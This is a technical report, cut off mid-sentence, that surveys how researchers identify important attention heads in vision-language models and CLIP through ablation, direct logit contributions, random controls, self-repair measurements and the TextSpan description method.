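# Methods for identifying attention heads that matter in vision-language models

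## Attention heads in vision-language models and what it means for one to matter

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most are transformers, which process their input through a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains a few dozen attention heads, small units that work in parallel. A head gathers information from other positions in the input and adds the result to a running vector that later layers use. A mid-sized model has roughly a thousand heads. When it names what is in a picture, its answer often depends largely on a small set of them.

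Researchers look for the heads that matter partly to understand the models and partly to change them. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) suppressed or strengthened chosen concepts in a model's output by editing about 1% of its heads. Selected heads can also serve as a classifier. In *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) combined a few heads to classify images better than the model's own output does, with no further training. Both groups had to rank the heads first, but they used different properties to do it.

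### From image to answer

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model that appears often in this research, consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language-model decoder. The dimensions given here come from its configuration file on Hugging Face. The vision encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through 24 transformer layers. LLaVA-NeXT uses the vectors from the second-to-last layer, each 1,024 numbers long.

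The projector, a small two-layer network according to *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), converts each of these vectors to the decoder's width of 4,096 numbers. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, have the same format as those that represent pieces of words. For larger pictures, LLaVA-NeXT adds sub-images to the overview. *On Efficient Language and Vision Assistants for Visually-Situated Natural Language Understanding* (2024) gives the token count as (1 + m) × n for m sub-images of n patches each, so four sub-images bring the total to about 2,900.

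The decoder is Mistral-7B-Instruct, originally a text-only language model. It receives the image tokens and question tokens as one sequence, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The decoder computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at the last position, produces one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Information from the image therefore has to reach the last position. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention between groups of positions and found that, in the middle layers, the critical information moves from the question's positions to the last one. De Senneville and colleagues found a compatible pattern in another model, Qwen2-VL, by training simple classifiers on vectors from successive layers. Accuracy from the averaged image tokens stopped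 improving once those tokens entered the decoder, while accuracy from the last position kept rising from layer to layer.

CLIP, the model that supplied LLaVA's vision encoder, classifies images without generating words. It has separate encoders for images and text. To classify a picture, it turns the picture into one vector and each candidate label, in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", into another. It then takes the dot product of the image vector with each text vector and picks the label with the highest value. The two encoders do not interact before that comparison. In a generative model, the decoder processes image and text together, so the wording of the question can change how the model represents the picture. Even so, many generative models that contain CLIP's vision encoder score lower than CLIP on classification, as de Senneville and colleagues point out.

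### What one head computes

Take one layer of the decoder and one position *p* in the sequence. The residual stream at *p* is the running vector for that position. The layer first rescales it to a standard size; call the result $x_p$. Each head multiplies $x_p$ by three learned matrices of its own or, for keys and values, by matrices that it may share with neighbouring heads:

$$q_p = W_Q x_p, \qquad k_p = W_K x_p, \qquad v_p = W_V x_p$$

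These are the query, the key and the value. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B each has 128 numbers. The match between the query at *p* and the key at an earlier position *j* determines how much position *j* contributes, and the value at *j* is the content it contributes. The head compares its query with every available key and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{p,j} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le p} \exp(q_p \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

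Here *d* is the length of the query, 128. (Mistral also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, which the formula leaves out.) The head then averages the values with these weights, and its output projection $W_O$ converts the average to the full width of the residual stream:

$$a_p = \sum_{j \le p} A_{p,j}\, v_j, \qquad o_p = W_O\, a_p$$

Papers use "head output" for both of these vectors. This report calls $a_p$, which has 128 numbers, the attention vector, and $o_p$, which has 4,096 numbers, the head output. The head adds $o_p$ to the residual stream.

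In practice, software joins the attention vectors of all 32 heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into 32 blocks of 128 columns, one block per head, gives the same result as a sum:

$$W_O^{\text{layer}}\,[a_p^{1}; \ldots; a_p^{32}] = \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^{h} a_p^{h} = \sum_{h=1}^{32} o_p^{h}$$

The layer adds this sum to the residual stream. A feed-forward block, which treats each position separately, then adds another vector. After the last layer, the residual vector at *p* is the token's initial vector plus every head output and every feed-forward output at that position. This decomposition is exact and lets researchers study heads one at a time, but its terms depend on one another because later layers compute their outputs from what earlier heads have added.

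To get from the last residual vector to a word, the model uses its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has 32,064 rows of 4,096 numbers. After a final rescaling of the residual vector *r*, the dot product with row $u_t$ gives the logit of token *t*:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(r)$$

A logit is a token's raw score, and a further step converts all the logits into probabilities. Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction in the same space as the head outputs, so a head output that points along the row for "forest" raises that token's logit. The logit lens is a method that uses this to interpret intermediate vectors as words.

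### Making a generative model classify

A model that writes free text has no built-in list of classes, so researchers put the list in the prompt. Basile and colleagues asked what digit, traffic sign, texture or remote sensing scene an image showed, told the model to answer exactly with one of the class names that followed, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They used the datasets MNIST and SVHN for digits, GTSRB for German traffic signs, DTD for textures, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 for views of land from above. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

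In this set-up, an intervention can lower accuracy even if the model still recognises the image. If the label is "forest", the answer "a forest" is marked wrong, so a change in wording is enough to lower the score. The prompt also lists the correct class name, so a head may help by copying the name from the list to the answer rather than by recognising the image. When a class name takes several tokens, the logits at the end of the prompt determine only the first token.

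### How many heads there are

Head counts for these models refer to the decoder. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's vision encoder has another 24 × 16 = 384 heads, which rankings of decoder heads omit. Its decoder has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, according to Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) in *Mistral 7B*. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 28 layers, a width of 3,584 and a head size of 128, which implies 28 heads per layer and 784 in all. Qwen2-VL has the same total. The Gemma figures come from *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), and those for Qwen3-VL-8B come from Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*.

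| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | 32 heads as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 28 | 784 | 4.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 48 | 16 | 768 | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 32 | 1,152 | 2.8% |

Disabling 32 heads is thus a larger intervention in Gemma3-12B than in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, although Gemma3-12B is the bigger model. Head counts also don't show that some heads share keys and values. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, each layer has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set but have different queries and output projections.

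### What "matters" can mean

Studies that rank heads measure at least five properties, and each gives a reasonable meaning to the claim that a head matters for classification.

A head may raise the logit of the correct class word directly, without relying on later layers, because its output has a large positive dot product with that word's row of the unembedding matrix.

Another measure is the proportion of a head's output that consists of class words. Basile and colleagues keep only the unembedding rows for the class names, use a greedy algorithm called SOMP to reconstruct each head's outputs over a dataset from those rows, and rank heads by the fraction reconstructed. This fraction doesn't reflect the output's size or whether the class is correct. A long vector with a tenth of its squared length in class-word directions can raise a logit more than a short vector that lies entirely in those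 directions.

A head can separate the classes without using words, by producing similar vectors for images of one class and different vectors for images of another, so that a simple classifier can tell them apart. De Senneville and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-VL with 1,000 small tasks, each with ten classes and four labelled images per class. About a quarter of the 784 heads supported better classification than the final vector at the last position, from which the model produces its answer. A handful did so by more than 10%. The researchers ranked the heads separately for each task by measured accuracy, so luck probably inflates the highest scores, but class information is clearly common among heads.

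A head may attend to the relevant region, meaning that its total attention weight on the image tokens covering the object is large. This describes where the head draws information from, but not what it passes on. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) score heads this way in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, but warn that attention to the right region does not establish that a model needs the head.

A head is necessary if the model's accuracy falls when researchers disable it, an intervention known as ablation. Whether a head is necessary depends on the rest of the network, since other heads may duplicate the useful work it does. A head may also be necessary even though it carries no information about the image, because it helps the model follow the instruction to answer with a listed name.

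A head can have some of these properties without the others, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model has to tell a handwritten three from an eight, and its residual vectors have only three coordinates. The unembedding row for "three" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "eight" is (0, 1, 0). The head attends to the left side of the digit, where an eight is closed and a three is open. It writes (0, 0, 2) for a three and (0, 0, −2) for an eight. Its output separates the classes perfectly and it attends to the right spot, but its output's dot product with both class rows is zero, so it adds nothing directly to either word's logit and the class words explain none of its output.

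The model may or may not need this head to answer correctly. If a later feed-forward block uses the third coordinate to favour "three" or "eight", and nothing else supplies that coordinate, removing the head ruins the answer. If five other heads write the same signal, removing this one may change nothing.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) examined how models count objects in a picture and classified the twenty heads that ranked highest under ablation. Some heads' outputs decoded to the correct number, though these heads attended comparatively little to the image. Others put more than half of their attention on the image but did not encode a number. Ranking heads by only one of these properties would have missed some that the model used.

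Park, Yu and colleagues measured such a mismatch on a related task, finding which of several images a question refers to. In four models of 1,152 heads each, they ranked the heads by attention to the correct image, and again by how well a small trained retriever could identify that image from a head's attention vector. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top hundred of both rankings. Unrelated rankings would share about nine, so the two properties do tend to occur together. Setting heads to zero reduced accuracy most consistently when they were in both top hundreds. The vectors of heads only in the retriever's top hundred contained enough information to identify the image, but zeroing these heads reduced accuracy little more than zeroing random ones. The overlap could be larger or smaller when the task is to name an image's class.

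## Removing heads and measuring the loss of accuracy

Ablation can also test a whole ranking of heads, as Basile and colleagues do. If disabling the 16 highest-ranked heads sharply lowers classification accuracy and disabling 16 others does not, the ranking has identified heads that affect the answer. The size of the loss depends on how the researchers disable a head, how many they disable at once and which other heads they use for comparison.

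### The pruning studies of 2019

The test dates to 2019, when two groups asked how many heads a trained text transformer could do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. They studied a model that translates English into French and a version of BERT, a text encoder, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

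"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reports that only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when each was removed on its own. For four of those eight, removal raised the score. Removing all but one head in a single layer usually lowered BLEU only slightly, but doing so in the last layer through which the decoder attends to the source sentence lowered it by more than 13.5 points.

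To remove heads across the whole model they needed an order, because there are far too many combinations to try. They ranked heads by the average size of a gradient:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on example *x*, so $I_h$ estimates how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the head's mask. Removing about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, lowest scores first, caused no noticeable harm. Removing more made performance fall sharply.

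Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to drop. They gave each encoder head a gate $g_h$ and continued to train a finished translation model with a penalty for open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, and a larger λ closes more gates. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film and television subtitles, removing all but four lowered it by 0.25 BLEU. Heads with an identifiable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object, were removed last.

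These figures are much more dramatic than those of Michel and colleagues, partly because the encoder's weights could adjust as the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the others. The result therefore doesn't mean that the original model made no use of the 38 heads. Michel and colleagues left the weights unchanged, as do the tests on vision-language models. To test a ranking, those tests remove the highest-ranked heads first and measure how fast accuracy falls, whereas pruning removes the least important heads first to see how long performance lasts.

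### Ways to disable a head

The 2019 mask is a special case of scaling. If an intervention multiplies a head's output $o$ by a factor α, the residual stream changes by

$$\alpha o - o = (\alpha - 1)\,o$$

Setting α = 0 removes the head's output $o$ from the stream. With α = −1, the output's sign is reversed, which shifts the stream by $-2o$, twice as far as removing the head does. Basile and colleagues use this sign inversion in their classification tests. Values above 1 strengthen the head.

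Researchers can also replace a head's output or change what the head attends to. In the table, $\bar{o}$ is the head's average output over many inputs and $o(x')$ is its output for another input.

| Intervention | New head output | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Does the model need anything this head adds? |
| Sign inversion | $-o$ | Does the answer withstand a reversal of the head's contribution? |
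| Mean replacement | $\bar{o}$ | Does the model need the part that varies between inputs? |
| Resampling | $o(x')$ | Does the model need the output that belongs to this input? |
| Uniform attention | Computed from equal attention weights | Does it matter which positions the head attends to? |
| Blocked image attention | Computed with zero weight on image tokens | Does the model need what this head takes directly from the image tokens? |

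Zeroing a head and inverting it can give different results. Suppose the correct answer is "forest", its logit exceeds that of "river" by 2, and one head supplies 1.5 of that lead. If nothing else changes, zeroing the head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays correct. Inverting the head reduces the lead by 3, which puts "river" ahead by 1. The head can therefore change the answer, but the model doesn't need it to answer correctly.

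The imaginary head that distinguishes threes from eights outputs (0, 0, 2) for a three and (0, 0, −2) for an eight. Inverting its output turns the signal for a three into the signal for an eight, so later layers receive false information, whereas zeroing gives them none. For an image of a three, resampling from an image of an eight has the same effect as inverting. If threes and eights are equally common, the head's average output is zero, so mean replacement has the same effect as zeroing.

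Most heads have a nonzero average output. A head may add much the same vector for every image, perhaps one that keeps answers in the requested format. Mean replacement keeps this constant part, which zeroing removes, so it is the better test of whether the model needs image-specific information from the head.

Papers do not name these methods consistently. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from corrupted text, uses "mean-ablating" to describe giving every available position equal attention weight. The head still passes on the average of the values from the current input, so some information about that input survives.

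Blocking a head's attention to image tokens may not cut it off from image information, because question tokens may already hold some of that information by the middle layers, and the head can still obtain it from them. For future work, Basile and colleagues suggest disabling heads only at the image token positions instead. This would stop a head from updating the image tokens but still let it operate at the last position.

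Any of these interventions can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that models may then behave erratically because they did not encounter such states in training. Zeroing can make the residual vector unusually short. Inversion may add a vector that the head never produces. An average over many images may resemble none of the actual outputs, and resampling combines one head's response to one image with the other heads' responses to another. Blocking the image tokens increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens, since the weights must still sum to one.

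Rushing and Nanda measured how removing one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, changed the length of the final residual vector. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct next token, zeroing shortened the vector every time, mean replacement shortened it 98.75% of the time, and resampling 90.66% of the time. The final rescaling divides by the vector's length, so shortening the vector magnifies everything that remains. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise either avoiding zeroing or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

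### The same heads under three interventions

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They split visual reasoning questions into steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic. For every head and function, they trained a classifier to recognise the function from the head's output, then selected the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers.

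They then disabled the selected heads in three ways: scaling them by 0.001, replacing their outputs with the average from a different function, or replacing their outputs with those for one random question from a different function. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct afterwards.

| Function | Scaled by 0.001 | Average from another function | Random question from another function |
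|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| High-level vision | 16.7 | 17.4 | 20.5 |
| Visual knowledge | 75.8 | 66.7 | 62.1 |
| Understanding text | 63.0 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Language knowledge | 57.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| Mathematics | 2.4 | 37.2 | 17.1 |
| Inference | 0.0 | 3.8 | 14.3 |
| Decision-making | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The three methods give nearly the same results for high-level vision, which includes object recognition and is the category closest to image classification. In other categories, their results can differ widely, and the method that reduces accuracy more varies. For language knowledge, scaling left 57% of answers correct, while average replacement left only 10%. For mathematics, scaling reduced accuracy far more than average replacement did.

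The replacements add information as well as delete it. Heads for language knowledge, for example, received outputs from questions about high-level vision, which may have caused some of the errors. The two replacement methods were also not tested on random heads, so it is unknown how much replacing any 10% of heads would reduce accuracy. The samples also seem small, since 2.4% in mathematics would be one question in 41. Gaps of a few points therefore mean little, but the large ones are reason enough not to compare a ranking tested by scaling with one tested by replacement.

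### Normalised accuracy and the budget

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the untouched model and $A_k$ its accuracy after an intervention on the *k* highest-ranked heads. The normalised accuracy is

$$N_k = \frac{A_k}{A_0}$$

A value of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the model has lost half of its accuracy. Values slightly above 1 occur when an intervention happens to improve accuracy. Basile and colleagues use budgets (*k*) of 8, 16 and 32 heads.

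The curve of $N_k$ against *k* starts at 1. If two rankings are compared on the same model and dataset with the same intervention, the one whose curve falls faster has more influential heads near the top. Two curves can cross, so one ranking may do better at 8 heads and another at 32.

The choice of budget matters because every ranking looks effective if enough heads are removed. Jiang and colleagues found that masking up to 10% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B at random did little harm, while masking more than 25% caused a sharp decline. They measured these thresholds in only one model, and masked heads by scaling them by 0.001. Basile and colleagues inverted heads instead, and in some models inverting 32 random heads, less than 5% of the total, did clear damage.

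Zero is not the score of a model that has lost all information about the image, because such a model can still guess. With *C* equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/*C* and a normalised accuracy of

$$N_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1/C}{A_0}$$

For ten classes and a base accuracy of 90%, the chance level for normalised accuracy is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. A model that gives the same class name every time also scores 0.11. If the base accuracy is only 45%, the chance level rises to 0.22. A normalised accuracy of 0.25 is therefore more than twice the chance level in the first case but barely above it in the second.

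Accuracy near zero usually means that the model no longer gives valid answers. It may produce gibberish, stop immediately or phrase the answer in a way that exact matching rejects. Under inversion, the model may also consistently pick wrong classes from the list. When Basile and colleagues inverted 32 selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, normalised accuracy on the ten digits of MNIST fell to 0.00. Guessing would have given about 0.10 or more, so the model was not guessing.

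Reporting the share of answers that match any listed class would distinguish these cases. If 98% of answers still name a listed class but accuracy is at chance, the heads probably mattered for telling the classes apart. If only 3% do, removing the heads has broken the model's ability to answer, and accuracy is almost useless as a measure of recognition.

### Why losses do not add up

The accuracy lost when a researcher disables a set of heads $S$ is $L(S) = A_0 - A(S)$, where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $A(S)$ is its accuracy with those heads disabled. This loss generally doesn't equal the sum of the losses from disabling each head on its own.

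Removing two heads together can cause an error even when removing either one alone does not. For example, if two heads each add 2 to the correct class's lead over its closest rival and the rest of the network subtracts 1, the lead is 3. Removing one head lowers the lead to 1, which still gives the correct answer, but removing both lowers it to −1 and makes the answer wrong.

The sum of the losses from removing heads individually can also overstate the loss from removing them together. Suppose one head moves information about a traffic sign to the last position, and a later head depends on that information to raise the logit of the correct name. Disabling either head prevents that increase. If removing either one alone lowers accuracy by 30 points, removing both may still lower it by 30, not 60.

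The eight heads that cause the largest losses when removed individually are not necessarily the most damaging set of eight to remove together. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has about 3 × 10¹⁹ sets of that size, too many to test. The pruning experiments of Michel and colleagues offer some practical evidence, since removing heads in order of the gradient score worked better than removing them in order of the loss each caused alone. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites more recent work with learned gates in which a head's effect also depended on context and on other heads.

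Some heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy partly because they duplicate other heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model with *H* heads and *F* hidden features in the data. In that model, roughly *H* − *F* heads can be removed without much loss, which leaves about one per feature, though real models follow this pattern less neatly.

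Later layers can also change what they do after a removal, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output for other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the rest of the network can respond.

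When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, the total effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though removing a layer may also disrupt later ones. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect was most closely related to the response to its removal at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in that response.

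Some researchers had suspected that backups form because of dropout, a training technique that encourages them by switching off parts of a network at random, but this model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement for single heads in several families of language model, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}$$

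where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated and the prediction improved. On average, the final rescaling alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward block often compensated for a tenth of one head's effect. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, so there is no fixed set of compensating neurons to remove along with the head.

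Both studies used text-only models and measured logits, not image classification. The decoders of vision-language models have the same architecture, so similar compensation seems likely. Rushing and Nanda still expect the most important heads to stand out, because a few heads matter much more than the rest. The ranking is less certain for heads near the cut-off. If two of them contribute equally but only one has a backup, removing them one at a time will give them different ranks.

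A small loss of accuracy can also be misread as a sign of redundancy. On the texture dataset DTD, inverting 16 selected heads barely affected LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whereas inverting 32 reduced its accuracy considerably. Basile and colleagues take the weak effect of the first 16 as a hint of redundancy, but the ranking may have placed the necessary heads between 17th and 32nd. Inverting only heads 17 to 32 would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, there would be no need to suppose that the first 16 were backups for them.

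### What random controls have to match

Disabling any 32 heads may reduce accuracy somewhat. Researchers therefore also disable random sets of 32 heads, and disabling the heads a ranking selects has to reduce accuracy more than disabling the random sets does.

The random sets should also have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. A change in an early layer affects every later computation, while a head in the last layer can affect little except the final logits. If a ranking mostly selects heads from the middle layers, comparing them with heads drawn from the entire model would measure differences between layers as well as between heads. In the 2019 translation model, reducing a layer to a single head had almost no effect on the BLEU score in some layers but lowered it by more than a third in another.

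Basile and colleagues draw each control set from the same layers as the selected heads and exclude the selected heads themselves. This gives a cleaner contrast, but it also makes removing a control set less harmful to accuracy than removing a truly random set, which would sometimes contain a selected head. A layer also has too few heads left for a control if the ranking selects more than half of them. In Gemma3-12B, for example, selecting nine of the 16 heads in a layer leaves only seven for a control that needs nine.

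One random set of heads is not enough, because the damage can vary widely between sets. In a hypothetical model of 1,024 heads where disabling any one of ten crucial heads ruins the answer, a random set of 32 has about a 27% chance of containing at least one of them, ignoring layers. A single draw would most likely look harmless, but it could also ruin the answer. When Basile and colleagues inverted ten random sets of 32 heads in Gemma3-12B, the middle half of the normalised accuracies on traffic signs ranged from 0.14 to 0.55.

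They use ten random control sets for each condition and report the median and interquartile range. Ten draws are enough to show a large gap but give weak evidence about a small one. If the selected set were another random draw, it would do more damage than all ten controls one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. Bringing that below 5% by rank alone takes at least 20 control sets. With more random removals, a regression can also estimate the effects of individual heads.

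Control heads from the same layers as the top-ranked heads can still differ from them in the norm of their output vectors. Zeroing or inverting a head's output changes the residual stream in proportion to that norm, so if a ranking favours heads with large norms, changing its top heads could lower accuracy more than changing the controls for that reason alone. Choosing control heads with similar norms would rule this out.

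Comparing the selected heads with random ones also doesn't show what the selected heads do. Removing heads that help the model follow instructions could lower accuracy more than removing random heads on every dataset, even if those heads have nothing to do with recognising images. A more direct test is to disable the heads selected for one function and measure performance on another. Jiang and colleagues did this and found that performance on a function fell more when they disabled its own heads. The equivalent test for image classification is whether removing heads selected for digits lowers accuracy more on digits than on textures or aerial photographs.

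## Direct contributions of heads in CLIP and the logit lens

Ablation measures a head's total effect on the answer, including its effects on later layers. Its direct contribution is only the part of the final output that comes straight from the head's own vector through the residual stream. Researchers can compute this from an ordinary run of the model. CLIP is the simplest case because its image and text vectors share one space, which lets researchers compare each head's contribution with a written description.

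### CLIP's image vector as a sum

CLIP's image encoder processes one extra position alongside the image patches, known as the class token, and takes the image vector from there. As in a decoder, the final residual vector there is the starting vector $z_0$ plus every head output $o_{l,h}$ and every feed-forward output $f_l$. A learned matrix $P$ then projects this sum into the space shared with text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, apply $P$ to each term separately, which gives the same image vector $m$:

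$$m = P z_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + \sum_l P f_l, \qquad c_{l,h} = P\, o_{l,h}$$

The vector $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head *h* in layer *l*. Its dot product with the text vector for "An image of a dog" is the amount by which the head raises or lowers the match with that label. CLIP also divides by the length of the image vector when it compares an image with text, but this length is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label matches best.

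The formula leaves out a normalisation step before $P$. This step subtracts the mean of the residual vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation during the run and treat them as constants. Normalisation then scales the residual vector by fixed amounts and adds a constant vector. They absorb the scaling into $P$ and divide the constant vector equally among the terms.

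To find out which terms matter, they replaced some of them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured classification accuracy on its 1,000 classes. Replacing all feed-forward terms at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest of three CLIP models, ViT-B-16. In the larger ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, it lowered accuracy by less than two points. They then replaced the attention layers' terms, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply.

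CLIP's early layers contribute indirectly, by supplying the late heads with their input. Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the terms in the final sum, which left that input intact, so their result doesn't show that CLIP could do without its early layers.

### Describing a head with TextSpan

ViT-L-14 has 16 heads per layer, so the last four layers contain 64. Gandelsman and colleagues developed TextSpan, an algorithm that describes what each of these heads contributes by picking a short list of sentences from a large pool. For the pool, they had ChatGPT write 3,498 general image descriptions, such as "Image with a red color", and turned each into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.

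The aim is to find a set of descriptions $\mathcal{T}$ that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in a head's contributions $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ to *K* images:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar{c}) \right\|^2$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the head's average contribution, and $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the chosen descriptions can reproduce. Trying every possible set would take too long, so TextSpan chooses one description at a time:

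1. Project the description vectors onto the space that the head's contributions span.
2. Take the dot product of every description with the head's contribution to every image.
3. Choose the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
4. Remove that description's direction from all the head's contributions, and add the removed part to a running reconstruction.
5. Remove the same direction from all description vectors, so that the next choice has to explain something new.
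6. Repeat from the second step until the list is long enough.

TextSpan describes a head by how its contribution varies across images. A head that contributes the same vector to every image has no variation to explain, even if that vector closely matches a text description.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each of the 64 head contributions with its reconstruction from 60 descriptions, and every other term with its average. ViT-L-14 then classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.3% for the intact model. Some of that loss comes from averaging the other terms, since averaging the feed-forward terms alone lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than equally large pools of common English words or random vectors for every number of descriptions per head tested.

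Many heads have lists of descriptions with an obvious theme. For one head in layer 22 of ViT-L-14, the top descriptions are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". The list for a head in layer 21 describes photographs from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Other lists have no clear theme, such as one that starts with dogs, a bridge and the letter R. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a clear role only together.

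People still have to name the theme of each list. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates this step for six CLIP models by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and having it label the rest.

### Removing heads because of their descriptions

A head's description is useful if it predicts the effect of removing the head. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water because it relies on the background. The researchers used the TextSpan lists to find heads that seemed to represent locations, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives each model's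 accuracy, in percent, on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Removing the location heads raised accuracy in all three models, most of all in ViT-L-14. The best of five random removals is a strict control, so the 15-point gap in ViT-L-14 is good evidence that the descriptions identified the right heads. The gaps of five and six points in the other models are weaker evidence. A random removal can raise accuracy by ten points in ViT-L-14, so an improvement alone doesn't show that a head represented locations.

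### Searching for heads that CLIP is better without

A search can also find harmful heads without descriptions. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched all layers of CLIP's image encoder using their Attention Ablation Technique. To suppress a head, they multiply its attention weights on the image patches by 0.1 and rescale the weights to sum to one, so the head draws more on the class token. Because this changes the head's output while the model runs, it also affects later layers, unlike the replacements in Gandelsman and colleagues' sum.

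The main test was retrieval, which means finding the image that belongs to a caption or the caption that belongs to an image. Mean recall is the share of searches that return a correct match, averaged over the top one, top five and top ten results. In a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads, suppressing a single head raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1% at best and lowered it by 3.7 points at worst. Suppressing all the individually harmful heads together raised it to 82.5%. On a separate test set, suppressing the same heads raised it from 81.1% to 82.6%.

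To look for better combinations, Lin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the most successful sets of heads. It scored each set on up to 1,000 image–caption pairs by

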